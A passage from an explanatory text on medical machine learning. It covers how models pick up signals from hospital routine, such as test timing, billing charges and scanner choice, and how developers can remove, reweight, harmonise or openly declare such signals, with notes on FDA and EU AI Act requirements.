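Doctors generally see only sick patients at four in the morning, and they seldom repeat a blood test within a day unless they are worried. The timing of a test can therefore indicate how sick a patient is, even though having blood taken at that hour does no harm.

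Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests in which at least one of them helped. But this comparison used pairs of tests, so the models also had access to the interval between them. When the researchers used only one test per patient, timing and results performed about equally well. The best single predictor was the result or its abnormal flag for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday for 118. The models were also deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the study doesn't show that timing would matter as much in a model with the whole record.

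For most tests, the best model used both the test's timing and its result. Agniel and colleagues therefore oppose treating the traces of hospital routine as noise. They argue that an order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the record. They would include such signals openly and update the model as routines change. They accept that the model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

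They also point out that no clinician would delay a blood test to improve a patient's chance of survival. Knowing the hour of the test can improve a survival forecast without helping the clinician choose a treatment.

Even the amount of data about a patient can reveal illness. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. On a standard scale of physical health, where higher classes mean sicker patients, those in class four had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class one.

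### Predicting death from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform with hardly any measurements of the patient's body. They used hospital charges, which record that staff did a blood test but not its result. Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. They gave a neural network the charges from the first calendar day, along with basic facts such as the patient's age and whether the admission was an emergency. They then compared its AUC with those of published models trained on full records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

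| Outcome | Charges and basic facts | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with scores like these may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". They want a model to outperform one that uses only the charges before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

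The two sets of scores are less similar than they look. An AUC of 0.89 means that the model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5% at 0.95, so for deaths the full records more than halved the errors. Part of that difference may come from the comparison itself, because the full-record models came from only two hospitals and had 24 hours of data, whereas the charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm covered half an hour. But some of the 0.89 comes from age and the type of admission, not from anything clinicians did. The study shows that a model can score well without any test results, but not that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions.

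Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could confuse a doctor. Suppose she suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The test comes back normal, so she rules the condition out. A model that has learned from orders may still rate the patient as high risk because she ordered the test. She may then order more tests to find out why, and those orders could raise the score again.

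### When the user doesn't have the information

The case against using the scanner as a cue is much weaker if nobody has read the request form. Many hospitals have more scans waiting than radiologists can read at once, and triage software can put the urgent ones first. If the software ranks scans without using the request form, there is no earlier suspicion for the scanner cue to count twice.

At hospital A, 1,000 scans are waiting to be read, 100 of them from patients with cancer. The table shows how many scans without cancer a radiologist would read before reaching the average patient with cancer. It assumes that the lung model has an AUC of 0.70 for both suspected and unsuspected cancers, though unsuspected cancers are probably harder to see.

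| How the software orders the scans | All 100 cancers | 80 on scanner X | 20 on other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| By the lung model | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Scanner X first | 135 | 45 | 495 |
| Scanner X first, then by the lung model | 88 | 27 | 333 |

Using the scanner shortens the average wait a great deal, more than the lung model does, so the scanner is a legitimate feature for this purpose as long as the hospital keeps its booking rule. But the hospital could read scanner X's list first without machine learning. Better still, it could ask doctors to mark urgent requests, because the mark would keep its meaning after the hospital replaced the scanner. Rosset and colleagues likewise prefer a direct indicator to a patient number.

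Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest other uses for models that follow clinicians' actions. Administrators could use them to estimate how ill the hospital's patients are and how many staff it needs. Administrators usually haven't examined the patients, so the clinicians' judgement is new information to them.

A hospital could also compare such a model with one that reads images. If doctors' actions suggest that a patient is at low risk but the image model gives a high score, somebody should look again, since either may be wrong. This works only if the image model is independent of the doctors. An image model that has learned to rely on the doctors' choice of scanner will tend to agree with them, most reliably when they have missed something.

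### The patient nobody suspected

The average wait gets shorter, but not for the 20 patients whose cancer nobody suspected (last column of the triage table). They wait longer when scanner X comes first than they would in a random queue, and adding the scanner to the lung model lengthens their wait from 270 scans to 333. A second opinion would be most valuable for these patients, because the first one missed their cancer.

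The same thing can happen with a probability. Suppose one of these patients has a shadow that multiplies the odds of cancer by 8, and the hospital orders further tests for anyone whose probability of cancer is above 10%.

| What the estimate includes | Chance of cancer | Further tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 47% | Yes |
| Shadow and scanner | 16% | Yes |
| Shadow, with the scanner counted twice | 4% | No |

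The 16% figure is arguably right at hospital A, because a patient who didn't arouse doctors' suspicion is less likely to have cancer, whether or not the scan shows a shadow. The serious error comes from counting the doctors' judgement twice. But even if the model counts it only once, a patient with a fainter shadow could fall below the threshold. Some errors may also repeatedly affect the same kind of patient. If doctors at A tend to overlook lung cancer in people who have never smoked, a model that uses their choice of scanner will tend to miss it too.

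### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can also do harm when the decision it supports changes the treatment that made its prediction accurate. A well-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's models, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

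The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that one error, but they couldn't inspect the networks for others like it, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

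Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 of the project's patients to train a new model that shows the effect of each input. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with a lower risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients received earlier or more intensive care too.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimate that the odds of death in pneumonia patients were 20% lower with a history of asthma, more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 11%, about the average in Caruana's data, 20% lower odds mean a risk of 9%. That is the risk with the usual treatment. The data can't show the risk for such patients at home, because hospitals hardly ever sent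 them there.

A similar pattern appears in intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues found that patients with a dangerously high blood sodium level, above 155, were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The pattern held in three versions of the MIMIC database, together spanning three decades. Staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150, which probably explains the difference. A hospital that prioritised patients by predicted risk could therefore treat the more dangerous condition later.

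Asthma easily meets the first criterion, since patients can report it on arrival. It also seems to meet the second as long as hospitals keep treating these patients intensively, but that holds only until somebody acts on the model. A held-out test can't reveal this problem because its patients received the same treatment as those in the training data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from prognosis in similar terms. A prognosis assumes a particular standard of care, while whether a patient has a disease generally doesn't depend on what doctors do next.

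The same model could be correct for a different decision. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says it suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care and doesn't decide who goes to intensive care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients if it didn't admit them.

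### Why age is different

Like the scanner, a patient's age can be a strong predictor without showing that an image contains cancer, and the radiologist already knows the age. But age is usually a legitimate input to a model of risk, because it is known in time for the decision, no hospital assigns it, and many diseases become more common or more dangerous as people get older. This is why the age control that Toufah and colleagues run never stops a study.

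Age is more useful for some predictions than for others. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, risk was flat up to 50 and rose steeply from 66 to 90. With everything else equal, the odds of death were almost twice as high at 86 as below 50. In their model of hospital readmission, which had thousands of other inputs, age made very little difference, and even being over 90 raised the odds of readmission by only about 3%.

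Age can also reflect hospital practice. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumped slightly at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the second jump could also be an artefact of the model. Lengerich and colleagues found jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 in older intensive care data. The first three became smoother over the years, but the jump at 80 remained. The body doesn't change abruptly at 80, so a team should investigate such jumps before using the model to choose treatments.

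A radiologist could also count age twice. This is easier to prevent, because age is a named field and the developer can tell her that the score includes it. A scanner trace enters through the pixels, so the developer may not know that the model uses it.

### Six inputs, judged by all three criteria

Regional prevalence resembles age in some ways. If cancer is more common in one region than another, a model that serves both should start from a different probability for each. But prevalence can't distinguish two patients from the same region. It also changes, so the hospital has to keep the figure up to date.

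The table below synthesizes the arguments in this section and the previous two, and is not a published standard. "Remove" means the model should not use the input as evidence of disease, though it may still use the scanner to interpret the image. None of the six inputs can support the claim that an image shows cancer, so the last two columns concern claims about risk.

| Input | Known in time and not a result of the outcome? | Stable where the model is used? | Useful to the decision? | Verdict |
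|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, at one hospital | Yes, if doctors choose it before the diagnosis | Only while the booking rule lasts | Yes for triage, no for a reader who knows the suspicion | Use openly with monitoring for triage, remove for a second opinion |
| Scanner, across hospitals | Yes, on the same condition | No, because routing differs | Only where the hospital routes patients by suspicion | Remove |
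| KDD Cup patient ID | Known in time, but cancer probably affected which patients the organisers included | No, because it depends on how they built the dataset | No, a direct indicator such as age would be better | Remove |
| Hospital name before referral | No, the field is still blank | The question doesn't arise | No | Remove |
| Patient age | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the user knows that the score includes it | Use |
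| Regional prevalence | Yes, if it comes from earlier patients | For a while, so it needs updating | Yes, for setting the starting probability | Use openly with monitoring |

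## Removing, balancing or declaring the signal

Deleting a metadata field, such as the scanner identifier, is not enough to remove the signal, because the pixels still contain traces of it. Developers can intervene when the hospital collects the scans, when they weight patients for training, when they prepare the measurements, or when they train the network. The earlier they intervene, the less they have to assume about what the traces look like.

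### Assigning scanners at random

The strongest remedy is to prevent a link between scanner and label from forming. Suppose hospital A gives each lung patient a 17% chance of being sent to scanner X, whatever the doctor suspects. A model then gains nothing, as at hospital B, by recognising the scanner, even through a trace that nobody has thought of. A few months of random assignment would produce a training set, and a model trained on it would not learn the shortcut, even if the hospital later went back to its old booking rule.

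A laboratory with stored tissue already knows the diagnoses, so it can divide the cancers evenly between its scanners and include both cancer and non-cancer samples in each processing batch. A balanced design like this is the main advice of Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*. Similarly, a team whose device drifts over time should alternate patients and healthy volunteers instead of scanning one group after the other.

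Random assignment fails if doctors have a medical reason to prefer scanner X for suspicious cases. The hospital could then randomise only the patients who can be scanned on either machine, but the training set would lack the others. Technicians can also restore the link by choosing a special preset for suspected tumours. Chance also leaves some imbalance in small datasets. With 100 cancers, anywhere from 10 to 24 could easily end up on X.

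### Scanning the same tissue twice

Pathologists can also isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same glass slide on several machines, which costs little. *SCORPION* (2025) is a dataset of tissue patches, each scanned on five machines. The tissue and the diagnosis are the same in all five images of a patch, so any difference in a model's output comes from the scanner.

Such pairs can also train a network. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

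(1 − α) × *d*(same tissue, two scanners)² + α × max(0, *r* − *d*(two tissues, same scanner))²

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings, *r* is a minimum distance and α balances the two terms. The first term pulls together the embeddings of two scans of the same piece of tissue. A network could minimise that term alone by giving every image the same embedding, so the second term pushes the embeddings of different tissues from the same scanner at least *r* apart.

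*SCORPION* reports that a related method made predictions more consistent across scanners without making them worse. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise recommends matched images for improving foundation models after their initial training. But rescanning a slide can't reveal the effect of the stain, because the stain is the same in every scan.

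Scanning the same person on more than one scanner is harder with CT, because a second scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Radiologists can scan test objects called phantoms, and MRI researchers can send a few volunteers from site to site. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, point out that this is costly and that the equipment may change afterwards.

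### Weighting the patients

If the scans already exist, the team can change how much each patient counts in training. The weight that makes scanner and label independent is

weight = P(label) × P(scanner) / P(label, scanner)

For a cancer patient on scanner X, this is 0.10 × 0.17 / 0.08, or 0.21. The four groups at the invented hospital A come out as follows:

| | Patients | Weight of each | Weighted total |
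|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, scanner X | 80 | 0.21 | 17 |
| No cancer, scanner X | 90 | 1.70 | 153 |
| Cancer, other scanners | 20 | 4.15 | 83 |
| No cancer, other scanners | 810 | 0.92 | 747 |

The weighted totals match what random assignment would produce on average. But each of the 20 cancers that nobody suspected now counts almost 20 times as much as a cancer on X, so one wrong label or blurred scan among them has a large effect. By a standard formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 100 weighted cancers are equivalent to about 29 unweighted ones.

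The method assumes overlap: every combination of scanner and label must occur. If only two of the 100 cancers had been scanned outside X, each would get a weight of about 41. If none had been, the formula would divide by zero. KAU-BCMD has this problem with image size, and resizing the images removed one trace but introduced another.

The team could also discard patients. It might keep everyone from scanner X and, from the other machines, all 20 patients with cancer and 23 of those without. Prevalence would then be about 47% in both groups. This keeps every patient with cancer but discards 787 without it, and the team has to correct the model's probabilities for the hospital's true prevalence afterwards.

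Either way, the team balances only what it has recorded. The "other scanners" may be ten machines with different cancer prevalences. Separating them would create 22 groups, one with cancer and one without for each of the ten machines and for X, and would leave very few of the 20 unsuspected cancers in any one group.

### Correcting the measurements

*Harmonisation* changes the measurements instead of the mix of patients. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches and each batch can shift the readings. ComBat estimates how the average and spread of each measured feature in a batch differ from the rest, and removes those differences. In imaging, the batches are scanners or hospitals, and the features may be the thickness of brain regions or the numbers in an embedding.

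The method assumes that the effects of the scanner and the disease can be separated. *PANDA* (2026), a paper on brain scans and tissue slides, points out that this can fail when the two are entangled, as they are at hospital A. Suppose a feature averages 10 in patients with cancer and 0 in the others, on every machine. There is nothing to correct. But 47% of the patients on X have cancer, so the feature averages 4.7 there and 0.2 elsewhere. The simplest correction subtracts each scanner's average:

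| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, scanner X | 10 | 5.3 |
| Cancer, other scanners | 10 | 9.8 |
| No cancer, scanner X | 0 | −4.7 |
| No cancer, other scanners | 0 | −0.2 |

The correction shrinks the average gap between patients with and without cancer from 10 to 6.9, which removes almost a third of the disease signal. It also creates a difference between scanners. Nygaard and colleagues describe both effects in genetic data.

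One option is to give the software the diagnoses, so that it compares cancer patients only with cancer patients. In this example it would correctly find no scanner effect. But in real data the estimate of the scanner effect contains some error, which the software applies to every patient on that scanner. If a later analysis ignores this error, its results will appear more certain than they are.

In Nygaard and colleagues' formula, the precision of a comparison between groups of *a* and *b* patients depends on *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This value is 42 within scanner X and 20 within the others, for a total of 62. An analysis that ignores the scanners uses 100 × 900 / 1,000, or 90, so its confidence intervals are about 17% too narrow. Adding more patients in the same proportions doesn't change that percentage.

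With less balanced data, the problem can be severe. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version on 17 chips, several of which held only one of the two. When they used ComBat to correct for chip differences and supplied the treatment groups, 2,011 genes seemed to differ between the drugs. When they instead included the chip as a variable in the final analysis, only 11 did. The original study had prepared its data differently, so this is not an exact repeat. In a second dataset with a more even design, the counts were 1,003 and 377. Including the chip in the final analysis reduces the power to find real differences, so some of the extra genes found with ComBat may be real. But the ComBat procedure inflated test statistics even when Nygaard and colleagues ran it on random numbers.

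One recommendation for data that are already unbalanced is to keep the batch as a variable in the final analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls this a one-step method. It can't help when each batch contains only one group, because batch and group effects are then completely confounded, as *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* explains.

### Harmonisation before prediction

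This version of ComBat is also a problem for prediction models because it needs each person's diagnosis, which is unknown for a new patient. Nieto and colleagues tested the effect using 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 healthy people from one site, and 10 patients and 100 healthy people from another. They also tested a balanced dataset. The table gives the AUC for recognising the patients from brain scans.

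| Harmonisation | Site linked to diagnosis | Site not linked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without the diagnoses | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with the test patients' diagnoses | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 |

When ComBat harmonisation was run without the diagnoses, it removed much of the useful signal. In a similar test with four sites, each covering a separate age range, the average error in predicting age rose from 6.2 to 15.9 years because the model predicted the average age for everybody. The dementia score looks better when ComBat is given the diagnoses, but it has then used the test set's answers. When site and diagnosis were not linked, harmonisation was safe but made no difference.

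PrettYharmonize, the researchers' own method, does not need a new patient's true diagnosis. It harmonises the patient's data once under each possible diagnosis, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. In simulated data where only the site predicted the label, it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to chance.

The 0.84 for dementia is less convincing, because the test patients had the same imbalance as the training patients. Knowing only the site gives an AUC of 0.91 by the formula for a yes/no signal, which is higher than any method in the table. The score therefore can't show whether PrettYharmonize detects dementia or still relies partly on the site.

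Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, avoided this problem by keeping centre and diagnosis unrelated in the test slides. They trained classifiers on embeddings from six pathology foundation models, using four datasets and two methods of combining a slide's patches. For each of the 48 setups, they strengthened the link between centre and class in five steps, from none to complete, and averaged the balanced accuracy over the whole range.

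ComBat lowered this average in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. It helped in 9 of 12 combinations on the Camelyon16 lymph node slides, by up to 7.8 points, but hurt in 11 of 12 on breast cancer slides from TCGA, by up to 8.5 points. A team therefore can't assume that ComBat will help until it has tried the method on data where the link is absent.

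Milder forms of harmonisation can do better. *LUMINA* (2026), a set of mammograms from several manufacturers, comes with a method that evens out the distribution of brightness within the breast. The method improved performance across several tasks and types of network. This is good evidence that differences between manufacturers reduce a model's performance, but weaker evidence about leakage, since a more accurate model can still recognise the machine. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) found that ComBat preserved differences due to age, but warns against mixing patients and healthy people, because ComBat then pushes both groups towards the same average.

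### Training the network to ignore the scanner

A developer can also penalise the network for representing the scanner at all. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine such a penalty with the weights described above. The "auxiliary label" is the scanner, which the team must know for the training images but not for new patients. Training minimises

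weighted prediction error + α × (weighted difference between scanners)²

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how much the distribution of the network's internal activations differs between images from the two scanners. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The penalty needs the weights. At hospital A, 47% of the images from X show cancer, compared with 2.4% of the others, so a network that detects tumours perfectly should have different internal representations for the two groups. An unweighted penalty would count that difference against it. Weighting makes cancer equally common in both groups, so the network can satisfy the penalty without discarding information about tumours.

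Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex in place of the scanner. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men had no abnormal findings.

| Training | AUC with the link intact | AUC with the link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

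The combination lost almost nothing when the link held and gained 0.06 over weighting when it didn't. The ordinary network is a poor baseline because it did badly even when the link held, and its results varied a lot across the five repetitions. An unweighted variant, which compares the groups separately among sick and healthy patients as Veitch and colleagues propose, reached 0.71 when the link didn't hold. Makar and colleagues suspect that dividing each small batch of training images by diagnosis makes the penalty hard to estimate.

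*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers more methods. Müller and Berens trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays, with sex as the shortcut, and drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, some of which they filtered to imitate a difference in acquisition. The shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images but disagreed with it in 95% of images in the hardest test.

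Most of their methods split the network's output into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalise statistical dependence between the two, using measures such as distance correlation or mutual information. Adversarial training instead rewards the network for making the shortcut unpredictable. The table shows the AUC in the hardest test and how accurately a simple classifier could still predict the shortcut from the disease part, where 50% is chance.

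| Method | Lung fluid, AUC | Sex still readable | Drusen, AUC | Filter still readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

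Rebalancing (repeating patients from the rare groups) produced most of the improvement on the X-rays. Adding distance correlation made the shortcut much harder to read but raised the AUC by only 0.01. On the eye scans, it raised the AUC by 0.08, though the results for rebalancing alone varied widely. Mutual information worked without rebalancing but took 52 and 76 minutes to train, compared with 3 and 10 for distance correlation with rebalancing. A team short of time could reasonably start with rebalancing and add a penalty only if tests show that the model still uses the scanner.

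These gains were measured with an extremely strong link. The odds ratio was 361 in the benchmark, compared with (80 × 810) / (90 × 20) = 36 at hospital A. In a balanced dataset like the benchmark's, an odds ratio of 36 corresponds to agreement in about 86% of images. At that strength, the methods hardly helped with the eye scans or a third dataset of handwritten digits, though several helped with the X-rays.

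The team also has to know which shortcut to remove. Müller and Berens cite earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays in which models could use another shortcut after one was removed. Their own benchmark has one known shortcut with two values, neither of which represents a real scanner.

Successful removal usually makes the headline result worse. At hospital A, the AUC of the mixed model should fall from 0.90 towards 0.70, because the scanner predicts cancer there. The within-scanner AUC should not fall. If it does, the remedy has probably also removed part of the disease signal.

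### Using an acceptable signal openly

For triage at a single hospital, the scanner may stay, but it should be a named input. The team first trains an image model that ignores the scanner, by one of the methods above, and then adds the scanner as a separate factor:

odds of cancer = odds from the image × scanner factor

At hospital A the factor is 8 for scanner X and 0.22 for the others. The order matters because if the team simply adds a scanner field to an ordinary network, the network can still use the trace in the pixels, even when the field is switched off.

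The software can then show a radiologist the estimate from the image alone, while it sorts the queue by the combined one. The team can also update the factor easily, without changing the network. Suppose the hospital buys a second X, and 70% of patients with cancer and 35% of the others now go to that type of machine. The factor becomes 0.70/0.35 = 2 for patients scanned on an X and 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 for the rest. Using the factor this way assumes, as Eastwood and colleagues' method does, that image and scanner are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis.

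Results should also be reported for each scanner, including the number of cancers, the within-scanner AUC and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, with margins of error. A scanner with no cancers in the test set should be listed as untested. Otherwise, a good overall average can hide that the model's performance on that scanner is unknown.

### An alarm for changed routing

The scanner factors are correct only while the booking rule stays the same. The simplest safeguard is to require the people who book scans to tell the model's owner before they change the rule. Somebody will eventually forget, so the hospital should also monitor the data.

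The hospital could count how many lung patients go to X each week. If it scans 100, about 17 should go there, and fewer than 6 or more than 28 would be very unusual. But the count would not change if the hospital started choosing the same number of patients at random.

The hospital can detect that change without biopsy results by counting how many patients on X the image model flags. In the earlier example, the model flagged 55% of patients with cancer and 5% of those without. Under the old rule it should flag 28.5% of patients on X, or about 19 of the 68 scanned there in four weeks. Under random assignment it should flag 10%, or about 7. An alarm set to go off at 8 or fewer flagged patients would detect the change within the first four weeks about three times in four, and would hardly ever go off by mistake.

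The alarm works only if the image model ignores the scanner. A model that still used the trace would keep flagging patients scanned on X after doctors stopped sending suspicious cases there. When the alarm goes off, the team can remove the scanner from the estimate by setting both scanner factors to 1 until it has enough new diagnoses to recalculate them.

### What regulators ask for

Companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling many kinds of medical software in the United States. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what to submit for devices that use AI. According to the FDA's summary, it covers the whole life of a device, including deployment and maintenance. It also contains an example of a model card, a short description of a model for its users, which would be a natural place to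 report results for each scanner.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. The agency has finalized a separate, related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers changes to a device that a company plans in advance. A rule for recalculating the scanner factors might belong in such a plan.

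Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Developers must document where the data came from and how they collected and prepared it. They must look for biases that could affect people's health and safety, and take steps to prevent them. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system.

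These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date applies to most cancer detection software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

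Article 10 doesn't mention scanners, but a developer who used hospital A's data would have trouble complying with it without describing the booking rule, which is part of how the data was produced.
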